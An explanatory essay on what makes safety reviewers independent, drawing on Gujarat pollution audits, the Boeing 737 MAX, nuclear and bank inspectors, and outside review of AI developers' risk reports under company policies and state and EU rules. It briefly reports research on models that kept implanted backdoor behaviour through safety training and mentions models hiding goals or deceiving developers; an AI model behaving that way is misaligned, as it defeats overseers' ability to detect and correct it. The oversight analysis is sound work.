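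## What makes a reviewer independent, outside or inside

The expert who checks a confidential annex should have had no part in the review, but that isn't enough to make them independent. The company might have picked someone it expected to be lenient, or someone who hopes to work for it next year. Independence depends on several arrangements that can vary separately, so it is more useful to ask about each one than to ask whether the expert is independent overall.

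| Question | What can go wrong | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the reviewer? | The company picks the most lenient candidate | A list of everyone the company approached |
| Who pays? | A harsh finding costs the reviewer money | All fees, gifts and free services |
| Who sets the scope? | The weakest part of the plan falls outside it | The questions each side proposed, and those they agreed |
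| Who may block publication? | The company removes unwelcome findings | The contract's terms and a record of changes |
| Who can end access? | The reviewer softens findings to be invited back | The notice period, and any duty to announce a withdrawal |
| Does the reviewer share the planners' beliefs? | Both overlook the same error | The reviewer's career history and any part in the plan |

Readers could answer most of the first five questions from a published contract. Brundage and colleagues note that AI companies usually give reviewers access to private information under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they want standard terms instead. Answering the last question takes judgement, because no contract records what a reviewer takes for granted.

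Selection can bias a review even if every candidate is honest. Suppose one qualified reviewer in five would approve a particular weak plan. If somebody else assigns the reviewer at random, the plan has a 20 percent chance of approval. If the company can sound out five reviewers and hire the most favourable, the chance is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that such arrangements affect what reviewers report comes from factories in western India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report the readings to the state regulator. The safeguards looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a factory for at most three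 years in a row, and could lose it for false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their two-year experiment covered 473 factories around two large cities. They chose about half at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
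- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

The size of the fee mattered as well as its source. Factories under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed the same:

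0.5 × 52,500 + 0.25 × 40,000 + 0.25 × 35,000 = 45,000

The researchers also sent the college engineers to a sample of factories still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these factories met the legal limit for airborne particles, but 59 percent of the engineers' back-checks were over the limit. Suspiciously, 73 percent of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks.

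Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80 percent, leaving roughly 5 false reports in every 100 readings:

28.8 − 23.4 = 5.4

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported higher pollution at factories assigned to them than at factories that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from better auditors joining the new system.

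Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the factories under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. An honest report put those factories at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where a factory was less than 50 percent over the limit.

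Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so their separate effects are unknown. They doubt that some would work alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no back-checks could keep the extra money, and a factory free to pick its auditor could choose a lenient one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but there was no randomly chosen group without it for comparison. The experiment lasted only two years, and in a longer one the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors.

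Most judgements about AI, such as whether a model is hiding bad goals, can't be checked by repeating a measurement, as a second team can do with a chimney's pollution ten days later. A back-check could still test whether a reviewer described the evidence fairly and followed up obvious doubts. METR divided Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report into 16 claims, so another team could have re-examined three of them, about a fifth, chosen at random. Assigning reviewers at random would be harder because few organisations can do this work, but even drawing lots between two qualified reviewers would take the choice away from the company.

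### Four seconds to respond in a Boeing 737 MAX

In Gujarat, auditors often misreported facts they could have measured. With the Boeing 737 MAX, engineers measured something important, but the result didn't reach the people who could have acted on it.

The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push its nose down automatically. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly soon after take-off. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

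Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air accidents, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and immediately take the right action. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would follow a memorised procedure that included using two switches to cut power to the motor. Because of these assumptions, Boeing rated the hazard "major", two levels below "catastrophic", and that rating allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor at a time.

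The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the assumed response time as four seconds. The table compares that figure with the committee's account of Boeing's simulator tests and the two investigations' accounts of three real flights.

| Situation | How pilots responded |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Within 4 seconds |
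| Simulator in 2012, one test pilot | In about 4 seconds, with good teamwork |
| Simulator in 2012, another test pilot | In more than 10 seconds, with a result the pilot called "catastrophic" |
| Lion Air, the day before the crash | Cut the power after several movements, with advice from a third pilot in the cockpit |
| Lion Air, the flight that crashed | Countered more than 20 movements in about six minutes without cutting the power |
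| Ethiopian Airlines, the flight that crashed | Began to counter the first movement after about 12 seconds, and cut the power after the second |

The Ethiopian crew used the switches at least 17 seconds after the first movement began. By then the nose was so far down that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The power seems to have been back on shortly before the crash.

The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators put the assumed pilot response time at three seconds rather than four. The longer figure probably includes a second for noticing the fault. Neither figure is close to how the crews responded on any of the three flights.

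Boeing's simulator tests had also left out much of what would confuse a crew. The engineers made the aircraft's nose move down without simulating the failed sensor that would cause this. In the real emergencies, that failure also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. According to Indonesian investigators' findings, reproduced by AirInsight, nothing in the cockpit immediately linked the nose-down movement to the memorised procedure.

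By 2016, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated 87 percent of the certification work to the manufacturer, Boeing, including plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Indonesian investigators found that the FAA had delegated the safety assessment of MCAS entirely, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

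Some Boeing employees had permission to act on the FAA's behalf. Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing issued six internal documents that repeated the warning about a response slower than 10 seconds, and at least four of these employees wrote, approved or received them. The House committee found no sign that any of these employees told the FAA about the warning. Boeing could find no record of sharing the documents with the FAA, and the FAA's rules did not require it to share them.

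Officials with less reason for hostility toward Boeing found problems similar to those in the House report, which Democratic staff wrote in harsh language. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* concludes that Boeing and the FAA followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. Staff working for the Senate Commerce Committee's Republican chairman found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's tests of pilots' reaction times while the aircraft was being recertified after the crashes.

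Delegation doesn't fully explain why the assumption survived, because the four-second figure came from the FAA's own guidance. A panel of international regulators, which the House committee cites, could find no studies to support it. An FAA engineer with no ties to Boeing would have been independent in pay and selection, but would have shared the planners' belief and might well have approved the figure too. The most useful outsider might have been an airline pilot who asked to try the emergency in a simulator with all the alarms going off.

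### What embedded reviewers can do

Boeing's authorised employees had an advantage over outsiders because they could raise problems early. In December 2015, fifteen months before certification, one of them asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. The following June, after a test flight, the same engineer raised a concern about MCAS activating repeatedly. Both problems later contributed to the crashes. Colleagues decided that no redesign was necessary, and the House committee found that the engineer did not take the concerns to the FAA.

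An embedded reviewer can find a weak assumption while it is still easy to change, but also needs someone to report it to if colleagues disagree. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team has at least part of this arrangement. Its leader, Evan Hubinger, said when introducing the team in January 2024 that its mandate was to show by experiment how the company's own methods for making models behave as intended could fail. That month the team published research in which models with deliberately implanted bad behaviour kept it through standard safety training. The result undermined an assumption Anthropic itself might have wanted to rely on, that such training would remove the behaviour.

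The team reviewed the 2025 sabotage report at the same time as METR. METR received an unredacted draft of the team's review shortly after starting work, and Anthropic later published a redacted version. Readers usually see less of an internal review than this, since reviewers' objections tend to stay inside the company.

Even so, the team's members work for the company whose conclusions they criticise. An outsider deciding how much weight to give their review would want to know who sets their pay and promotion, and whether they own shares that could lose value after a critical finding. The outsider would also want to know whether a manager responsible for a launch can reassign them, and whether they can take a disagreement to the board. None of this implies that the team has softened its findings, and its published work suggests that it is willing to embarrass the company. But people outside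 Anthropic can't rely on that willingness lasting under new managers or a tighter launch schedule.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has dealt with the same problem since the late 1970s by stationing its own employees inside power plants. Each site usually has at least two of these resident inspectors. The plant's owner must give them an office and let them go wherever regular employees can. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

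Resident inspectors report to an NRC regional office, which also sends other inspectors to the site. The residents see the plant at night, during repairs and when nobody is preparing for a visit. An outside team that came for six days, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI, would struggle to learn what an ordinary shift looks like.

Inspectors who are always on site have still missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a thin inner lining, about a centimetre thick, held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The corrosion had continued for years with resident inspectors at the plant. Some NRC staff knew about the acid deposits but did not recognise the danger, partly because people in the industry believed that dry deposits would do little damage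 to hot steel, and partly because the NRC regarded the plant as a good performer.

The inspectors had a separate employer and excellent access, but they shared the plant's belief about the acid. A corrosion specialist visiting for a day might have been more useful than another year of routine inspection. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be to have embedded reviewers keep a list of surprising observations and regularly show it to experts who don't work there.

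### Bank examiners and sympathy for the bank

Bank examiners who work at the same bank for years face more social pressure. They rely on its staff for information, see them every day and may hope to earn a banker's salary later. In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study why its supervisors had failed to deal with risks before the financial crisis.

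Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people, mostly New York Fed staff. Their internal study described supervisors who deferred too much to the banks and employees who were afraid to speak up. The organisation's desire for consensus made things worse, because each round of discussion could weaken a strong finding until everyone could accept it. Beim recommended hiring examiners willing to disagree and encouraging them to do so.

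Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed as an examiner in October 2011 and worked inside Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she says her superiors pressed her to change that finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published some of the recordings in 2014. In one, a senior colleague called a Goldman deal "legal but shady", but the examiners raised their concerns gently when they met the bank.

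The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations and said it had dismissed her because of her performance. A court ruled that the guidance she accused Goldman of failing to follow did not have the force of law, and threw out her lawsuit without deciding whether her finding was correct. Recordings made by one examiner at one bank also can't show how common such behaviour was. Beim's study makes them more persuasive, since he had heard similar complaints from other employees two years before she arrived.

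### Rotation, reporting lines and dissent

Moving reviewers regularly is the most obvious way to keep them from growing sympathetic to the people they review. The NRC has generally limited a resident inspector to seven years at one plant. But rotation doesn't remove financial incentives. Gujarat's auditors already had a three-year limit, and they still produced many false reports, because the next factory would also choose and pay its auditor.

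Frequent rotation also wastes knowledge. If a reviewer needs a year to understand a company, learning takes up half of a two-year posting but only a seventh of a seven-year one. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found in 2014 that the New York Fed had identified the need to examine the JPMorgan office later responsible for trading losses of about $6 billion, but never did. A reorganisation in 2011 had moved many people off the team, and they took their knowledge of the bank with them. A developer could preserve more knowledge by replacing its embedded reviewers one at a time and having each leave a written list of unresolved doubts.

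*Cooling-off periods*, which restrict direct moves between a company and its reviewer, are meant to keep reviewers from going easy on a company they hope to work for. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply in both directions. But AI safety is a small field, and a strict rule could exclude many of the people who understand the systems best. A reasonable compromise would be to bar people from reviewing plans they helped write and to require disclosure of other moves.

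A separate reporting line matters most when the reviewer's finding would delay a launch. If the manager of that launch can edit the review or decide the reviewer's bonus, people outside the team may never see the finding. An embedded reviewer at an AI company should therefore be able to send an unedited report to the board and to any outside reviewer.

People must also feel safe using the channel. An NRC employee can file a "differing professional opinion" against an agency decision, which is then considered by a panel that normally includes one of the employee's nominees. The agency must answer the objection in writing, but the procedure can't guarantee that colleagues will treat the employee well afterwards. In a 2020 draft survey of FAA safety staff, quoted by the House committee, 34 percent named fear of retribution as one reason employees don't report problems, and 49 percent believed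 that nobody would address their concerns.

A lack of whistleblowing complaints is hard to interpret. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had made one about the sabotage report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policies covered the sabotage report and that it had received no reports of noncompliance related to sabotage risks. That answer would be more reassuring if Anthropic could also show that employees use the channel for other complaints.

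### How independent METR is

METR's independence differs from one part to another. The table covers its reviews of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report and of OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss.

| Part | Anthropic's sabotage report | OpenAI's gpt-oss tests |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Anthropic invited METR | OpenAI invited METR |
| Payment | No fee | No fee |
| Scope | Anthropic asked for comments on the argument and redactions; METR added its own checklist | OpenAI set it in written guidelines |
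| Publication | Anthropic reviewed the text and changed nothing | OpenAI had to approve the text and required one significant edit |
| Access | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Shared beliefs | Some METR staff had commented informally on earlier drafts | METR was not asked to judge whether OpenAI's danger thresholds were justified |

METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies, which removes one of the main incentives that corrupted the Gujarat audits. But a developer that dislikes one review can decline the next, and METR can't study the most advanced private systems without access from their developers. The need for access therefore creates an incentive somewhat like the one a fee creates, and the Hugging Face investigation showed that worry about losing access can affect METR's decisions.

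Both developers could review METR's text because METR had signed nondisclosure agreements. METR considered this reasonable in Anthropic's case, given how much sensitive material it had seen. The two had an informal understanding that Anthropic would check the text for confidential information and would not try to approve METR's conclusions. Anthropic kept to that, and METR reports that the review did not lead it to change any conclusion or the tone. But an informal understanding may not hold when a report is more damaging, and METR would be better protected if the contract limited the company to objections about confidential information.

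The edit for OpenAI shows why such a limit would be useful. METR had asked OpenAI for clear danger criteria, and its draft review discussed the response by comparing an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential. METR complied, left its conclusions unchanged and disclosed the edit. OpenAI's reason was legitimate, but the comparison concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR thought OpenAI had only partly addressed, and readers can't judge how much the omission matters.

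OpenAI also narrowed the scope of that review. An earlier version of its guidelines covered both measuring and reducing the risk, but the final version covered only measurement. METR still made one low-priority suggestion for reducing the risk, which OpenAI did not adopt.

Critics are right that METR couldn't demand access or insist on a topic. Their case is weaker if they conclude that its findings simply serve the companies. METR published criticism of Anthropic's employee survey and disclosed the OpenAI edit, which outsiders would probably never have discovered. A reviewer that only wanted to be invited back would have had little reason to do either.

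METR would still depend on invitations even with more disclosure. A developer could remove that dependence by agreeing to several reviews in advance, with a public announcement if either side withdraws. Several developers could also pay into a pool that funds reviews and assigns reviewers. METR could refuse the money and still benefit from having the pool assign reviewers. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to making reviewers depend for payment on the companies they assess, and propose a separate nonprofit body to hold auditors accountable. Such a body would be well suited to doing back-checks.

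### Combining inside and outside reviewers

Embedded and outside reviewers can make up for each other's weaknesses if they don't work too closely together. Suppose an embedded reviewer would miss 40 percent of the serious flaws in a plan, and an outside reviewer would miss 60 percent because of more limited knowledge. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only:

0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

Together, the two reviewers miss 24 percent, less than either misses alone. But if the outsider reads the internal review first and looks only where it points, the pair may still miss 40 percent. METR received the stress-testing team's draft early in its 2025 review. This probably saved time, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than two separate verdicts would have been. It would be better for the outsider to write down initial doubts before seeing the internal review, and then compare the two.

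The same review also shows that outsiders and insiders can work well together. Anthropic corrected its checklist answer about training pressure on the model's reasoning because an outsider asked for details and insiders could look them up.

Combining two groups of reviewers helps least when both learned the same rule. Boeing's engineers and the FAA's officials both accepted the four-second response, so adding more of either would have done little. In the invented shutdown plan, an AI company's security staff and a team of AI evaluators might both accept the assumption that someone will answer the phone within 15 minutes. A nurse who has spent years trying to reach doctors at night would be more likely to question that assumption.

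## Which rules require review, and what follows from a finding

Outside review of a developer's plans helps only if reviewers can see the plans and someone has to fix the problems they find. A rule for AI developers should therefore make outside review compulsory, let reviewers challenge the worst-case assumptions rather than only check compliance, let them examine the emergency-response plan, and require the developer to act on their findings. No rule in force in December 2026 clearly does all four.

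### When Anthropic must call in a reviewer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, requires a full external review of a risk report only when two conditions are both met. The first is that the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has passed its threshold for automated AI research. The second is that the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone reading only that version couldn't judge whether to agree with the company. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of an earlier version, calls the first condition a very high bar.

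A model can pass the research threshold in two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or AI progress could double in pace, plausibly because of automated research, with a trend that seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the pace is a bigger change than it sounds. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two years of progress in one year would then be:

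9 × 9 = 81

METR's November estimate was close to this line. According to thezvi, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic since October 2025 had been about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The same source quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

But Cotra's opinion doesn't trigger a review, because the policy leaves that conclusion to Anthropic. The company decides by itself whether a model meets the threshold, which is the question on which an outside opinion would be most useful, and has to call in outsiders only if it decides that the model does. It has also reworded the threshold twice since April. Under the July wording, a model does not meet the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic's reason,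 that the threshold should catch the start of runaway self-improvement, is sensible, but the change makes a compulsory review less likely.

In April 2026, according to Anthropic's version history, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust also gained the power to request a review. The Trust is a body outside Anthropic's management that helps choose the company's board. It can request a review regardless of the model's abilities or how little the company has redacted, but the resulting review may be kept from the public.

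### Selection, timing and contents

Anthropic picks the reviewers after consulting its board, and the Trust has to approve them. They need experience of dangerous-capability tests and of how the results can be misleading. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The individuals also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of its staff. Anthropic wants to avoid teams whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on continued work with AI companies like itself. These rules handle the selection of reviewers better than most arrangements do, although the Trust can only approve or reject candidates Anthropic proposes.

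The reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust, with nothing removed except what the law requires or what Anthropic must withhold to protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to publish within 30 days. The public review could therefore arrive this long after the board sees the report:

7 + 30 = 37 days

The decision will have been made well before then. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report, and any deployment plans that follow from it, before the board receives it. Risk reports also come out only every three to six months, so a model released just after one could be in use for about seven months before a reviewer comments on it publicly. Anthropic must publish its own analysis sooner if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, but that analysis does not require external review. The company says it will try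 to have external reviews finished before the board's and may require this later.

The required contents of a review are good. Reviewers must assess the information, reasoning and redactions, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. So they can directly challenge a worst-case assumption. But they can review an emergency-response plan only if the risk report relies on it, and Anthropic doesn't have to follow their recommendations or even respond to them.

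The two executives keep the final say in most cases. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report when a decision relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that a model adds little to the dangers other companies' models already pose.

### Who reviewed the August 2026 report

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's most recent risk report, which was published on 14 August 2026. The review of the section on misaligned behaviour came out 67 days after the report, and the review of the section on automated research after 83 days. The 30-day target applies only to a full review under the policy and runs from the day reviewers receive the report, but these intervals suggest it would be hard to meet.

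The terms were also weaker than those of a compulsory review. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, but it didn't, and it redacted nothing. They made minor changes after Anthropic's comments and kept their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic had engaged them before it announced a new arrangement for evaluators.

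Neither review covered the section on chemical and biological weapons, which described the most serious lapse in the report. Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters affected about 50,000 contractors, many of whom the company's vendors had not screened well enough. The fault had also switched off the logging that might have revealed it. Anthropic later had one of its models search the affected conversations, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the rest came from deliberate testing.

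That is reassuring if the search worked. An outside reviewer could have checked this by reading a random sample of the conversations the model had not marked. When a review is compulsory, Anthropic must share each part of the report with at least one outsider, so someone outside the company would have received this section.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive the kind of access employees have and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. These steps go well beyond what version 3.4 of its policy requires. But Anthropic can rewrite its own policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Trust, and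 it issued five versions between February and July 2026.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves outside review to the company's discretion. OpenAI promises to have third parties test a model's dangerous abilities if it decides a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is available and feasible. It makes a similar conditional promise about stress-testing safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group may ask independent experts for an opinion on the evidence. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and the board can reverse their decision.

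The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser still. The company may bring in external evaluators if it needs their expertise to tell how close a model is to a danger threshold. When a model reaches a threshold, an internal governance body decides whether the safety case is good enough.

Neither framework requires the company to show outsiders its emergency-response plan or to answer their findings. OpenAI was therefore free to turn down half of the recommendations on gpt-oss. The companies may do better in practice than their written rules require. According to ETV Bharat, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea of giving independent evaluators employee-like access in September 2026. But a company can abandon a statement of support more easily than a commitment in its framework, and neither binds it as firmly as a law would.

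### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. A company that rarely uses third parties can meet this requirement by saying so. When a company releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

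The law similarly requires a developer to explain how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but does not require an outsider to test whether the response works. The developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Whether an event counts as an incident depends mostly on harm. For example, the definition covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of a model. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A filter that has been off for eleven months without anyone getting hurt would probably fall outside the definition, but a reviewer of worst-case assumptions would want this evidence because it shows how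 long a failure can last before anybody notices.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it relies on published frameworks and does not require an independent audit, but its deadline for reporting an incident is shorter, at 72 hours.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These laws can therefore make a voluntary promise enforceable if the company puts it in the framework it writes to comply with them. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its compliance framework. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports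 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Wanting flexibility is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but the arrangement also means that a breach of the policy's external review rules might embarrass Anthropic but not lead to a fine.

### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its 2025 Code of Practice sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act.

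Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, the code's term for large-scale dangers such as biological attacks or loss of control. A signatory can skip these tests if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

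This is the nearest thing to compulsory outside review now in force, but it is mainly a review of models rather than of plans.

The code comes closer to addressing worst-case assumptions in its requirements for the company's own report to the European AI Office. The report must justify the decision to proceed, state the safety margins and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. That is close to a list of the assumptions the decision depends on. A regulator could ask for evidence on each one, much as American supervisors did with JPMorgan's plan for moving cash.

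The code sets deadlines for a company's first report on an emergency. These range from two days after the company learns of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The company must also describe how it responded. As in California, outsiders see the emergency arrangements only after the company has used them in a real emergency.

| Rule | Is outside review compulsory? | Can reviewers test assumptions? | Does it reach emergency plans? | Must the developer act on findings? |
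|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | In one special case, or if the Trust asks | Yes | If the risk report relies on them | No |
| OpenAI's framework | No | If invited | No | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No | If invited | No | No |
| California and New York | No | No | Developers describe them; no outside test | If they have broken their own framework |
| EU code | Usually, for model tests | In part | Mostly through incident reports | If the risk is unacceptable |

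### Illinois and the shortage of auditors

The table leaves out Illinois, whose audits have not begun. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

How much these audits reveal will depend on whether auditors assess the framework itself or only check that the company followed it. An auditor checking only compliance could have approved the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX without asking where the assumed four-second pilot response time came from.

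The audits may also never happen in their present form. thezvi describes a draft federal bill, which Anthropic shared with Congress, that would have overridden significant parts of state law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed federal legislation that would itself include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. A national law could strengthen or weaken review, depending on what replaces the state rules.

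The most common practical objection to compulsory audits is that hardly anyone is qualified to do them. Anthropic's policy calls external review an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. METR also said early on that it was short of staff and couldn't promise thorough work at short notice, though it thought companies' reluctance to give access was the bigger obstacle.

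Some rough arithmetic helps here. For its study of the pace of research at Anthropic, METR received internal data from the company over a period of about 11 weeks. If one team needs 11 weeks for a study of that size, it can do between four and five a year:

52 ÷ 11 ≈ 4.7

Suppose a full yearly audit needs four such studies, on biology, cybersecurity, misaligned behaviour and automated research. Auditing nine developers would take 36 studies, or about eight teams:

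36 ÷ 4.7 ≈ 7.7

Eight expert teams is a lot for a small field, but training that many by 2028 isn't unrealistic. Reviewing security and emergency plans would require more specialists, many of whom already work in other industries.

Supporters of mandates reply that auditors will appear once companies have to hire them. Funding does seem to expand the supply of auditors. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, partly for risk assessments and incident investigations. But those were donations, so they don't show that a legal duty to hire auditors would have the same effect.

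The pollution audits in Gujarat are a better test of the reply, and they only partly support it. The state's mandate did create a supply of auditors, but many of them reported what the factories wanted. A law that creates demand for audits without also addressing how auditors are chosen and paid, and whether their work is rechecked, could produce many auditors who provide very little scrutiny.

The European exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is a reasonable way to cope with a shortage, but a developer could abuse it by offering poor terms and then reporting that nobody suitable applied. Regulators should ask to see the terms as well as the advertisement. Illinois has instead given everyone about a year and a half to prepare.

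### What would happen to one finding

Suppose a reviewer finds that the person authorised in the shutdown plan takes six hours to reach at night. The consequences depend on the rules governing the review.

A finding might remain a private note. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements. METR had neither the right nor the duty to report its findings outside the companies, and nobody formally expected them to affect a release. A company could still fix its roster after such a note, and a sensible one would, but outsiders wouldn't know if it didn't.

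Under Anthropic's current policy, a reviewer doing a required review could publish the finding as long as the description revealed no confidential details. Publication can bring a quick response. In May 2026, METR's objections to the section on automated research led Anthropic to plan changes to its report, and METR (2026) published an updated review in anticipation of those changes. METR promised another update if the final wording materially affected its opinions.

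In November, METR disagreed with Anthropic more bluntly, saying that the public August report "overall understates" how much research was speeding up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, is one of the two people who decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. He replied publicly and at length the same day, though he was not required to, and promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its own policy. Neither disagreement is known to have delayed a model.

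A *required reply* would be a modest next step. The developer would have to answer each significant finding in writing by a fixed date, either accepting it or giving a reason for rejecting it. The company would still make the decision, and the burden would be small. A required reply would also stop an awkward finding from being forgotten, as the main result of Exercise Cygnus was. None of the three developers' policies requires this.

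Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has to wait for an outside reviewer before deploying a model, though Anthropic's board and Trust could refuse to approve a report that depends on marginal risk, and OpenAI's board could reverse its executives' decision. Signatories to the EU code of practice must hold back, restrict or withdraw a model if they judge its risk unacceptable. They initially make that judgement themselves, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and it can order a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market.

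California's attorney general can seek a penalty for the slow phone call only if the delay broke a promise in the company's framework. Missing a 15-minute limit would be a clear violation, but whether staff responded "promptly" would be open to dispute. The law therefore gives companies a reason to make vague promises, which are also the hardest for a reviewer to test.

European fines depend on the Act's own duties as well as the company's promises, and they can be much larger. The maximum is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion:

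0.03 × 10,000,000,000 = €300 million

Limits on expansion may persuade a company more than even that sum would. After rejecting Wells Fargo's living will, bank supervisors barred it from certain kinds of expansion until it fixed the plan, so any delay prolonged the restrictions. An AI regulator with the same power could let a company keep running its existing models but forbid it to release a more capable one until it had someone answering the phone at night.
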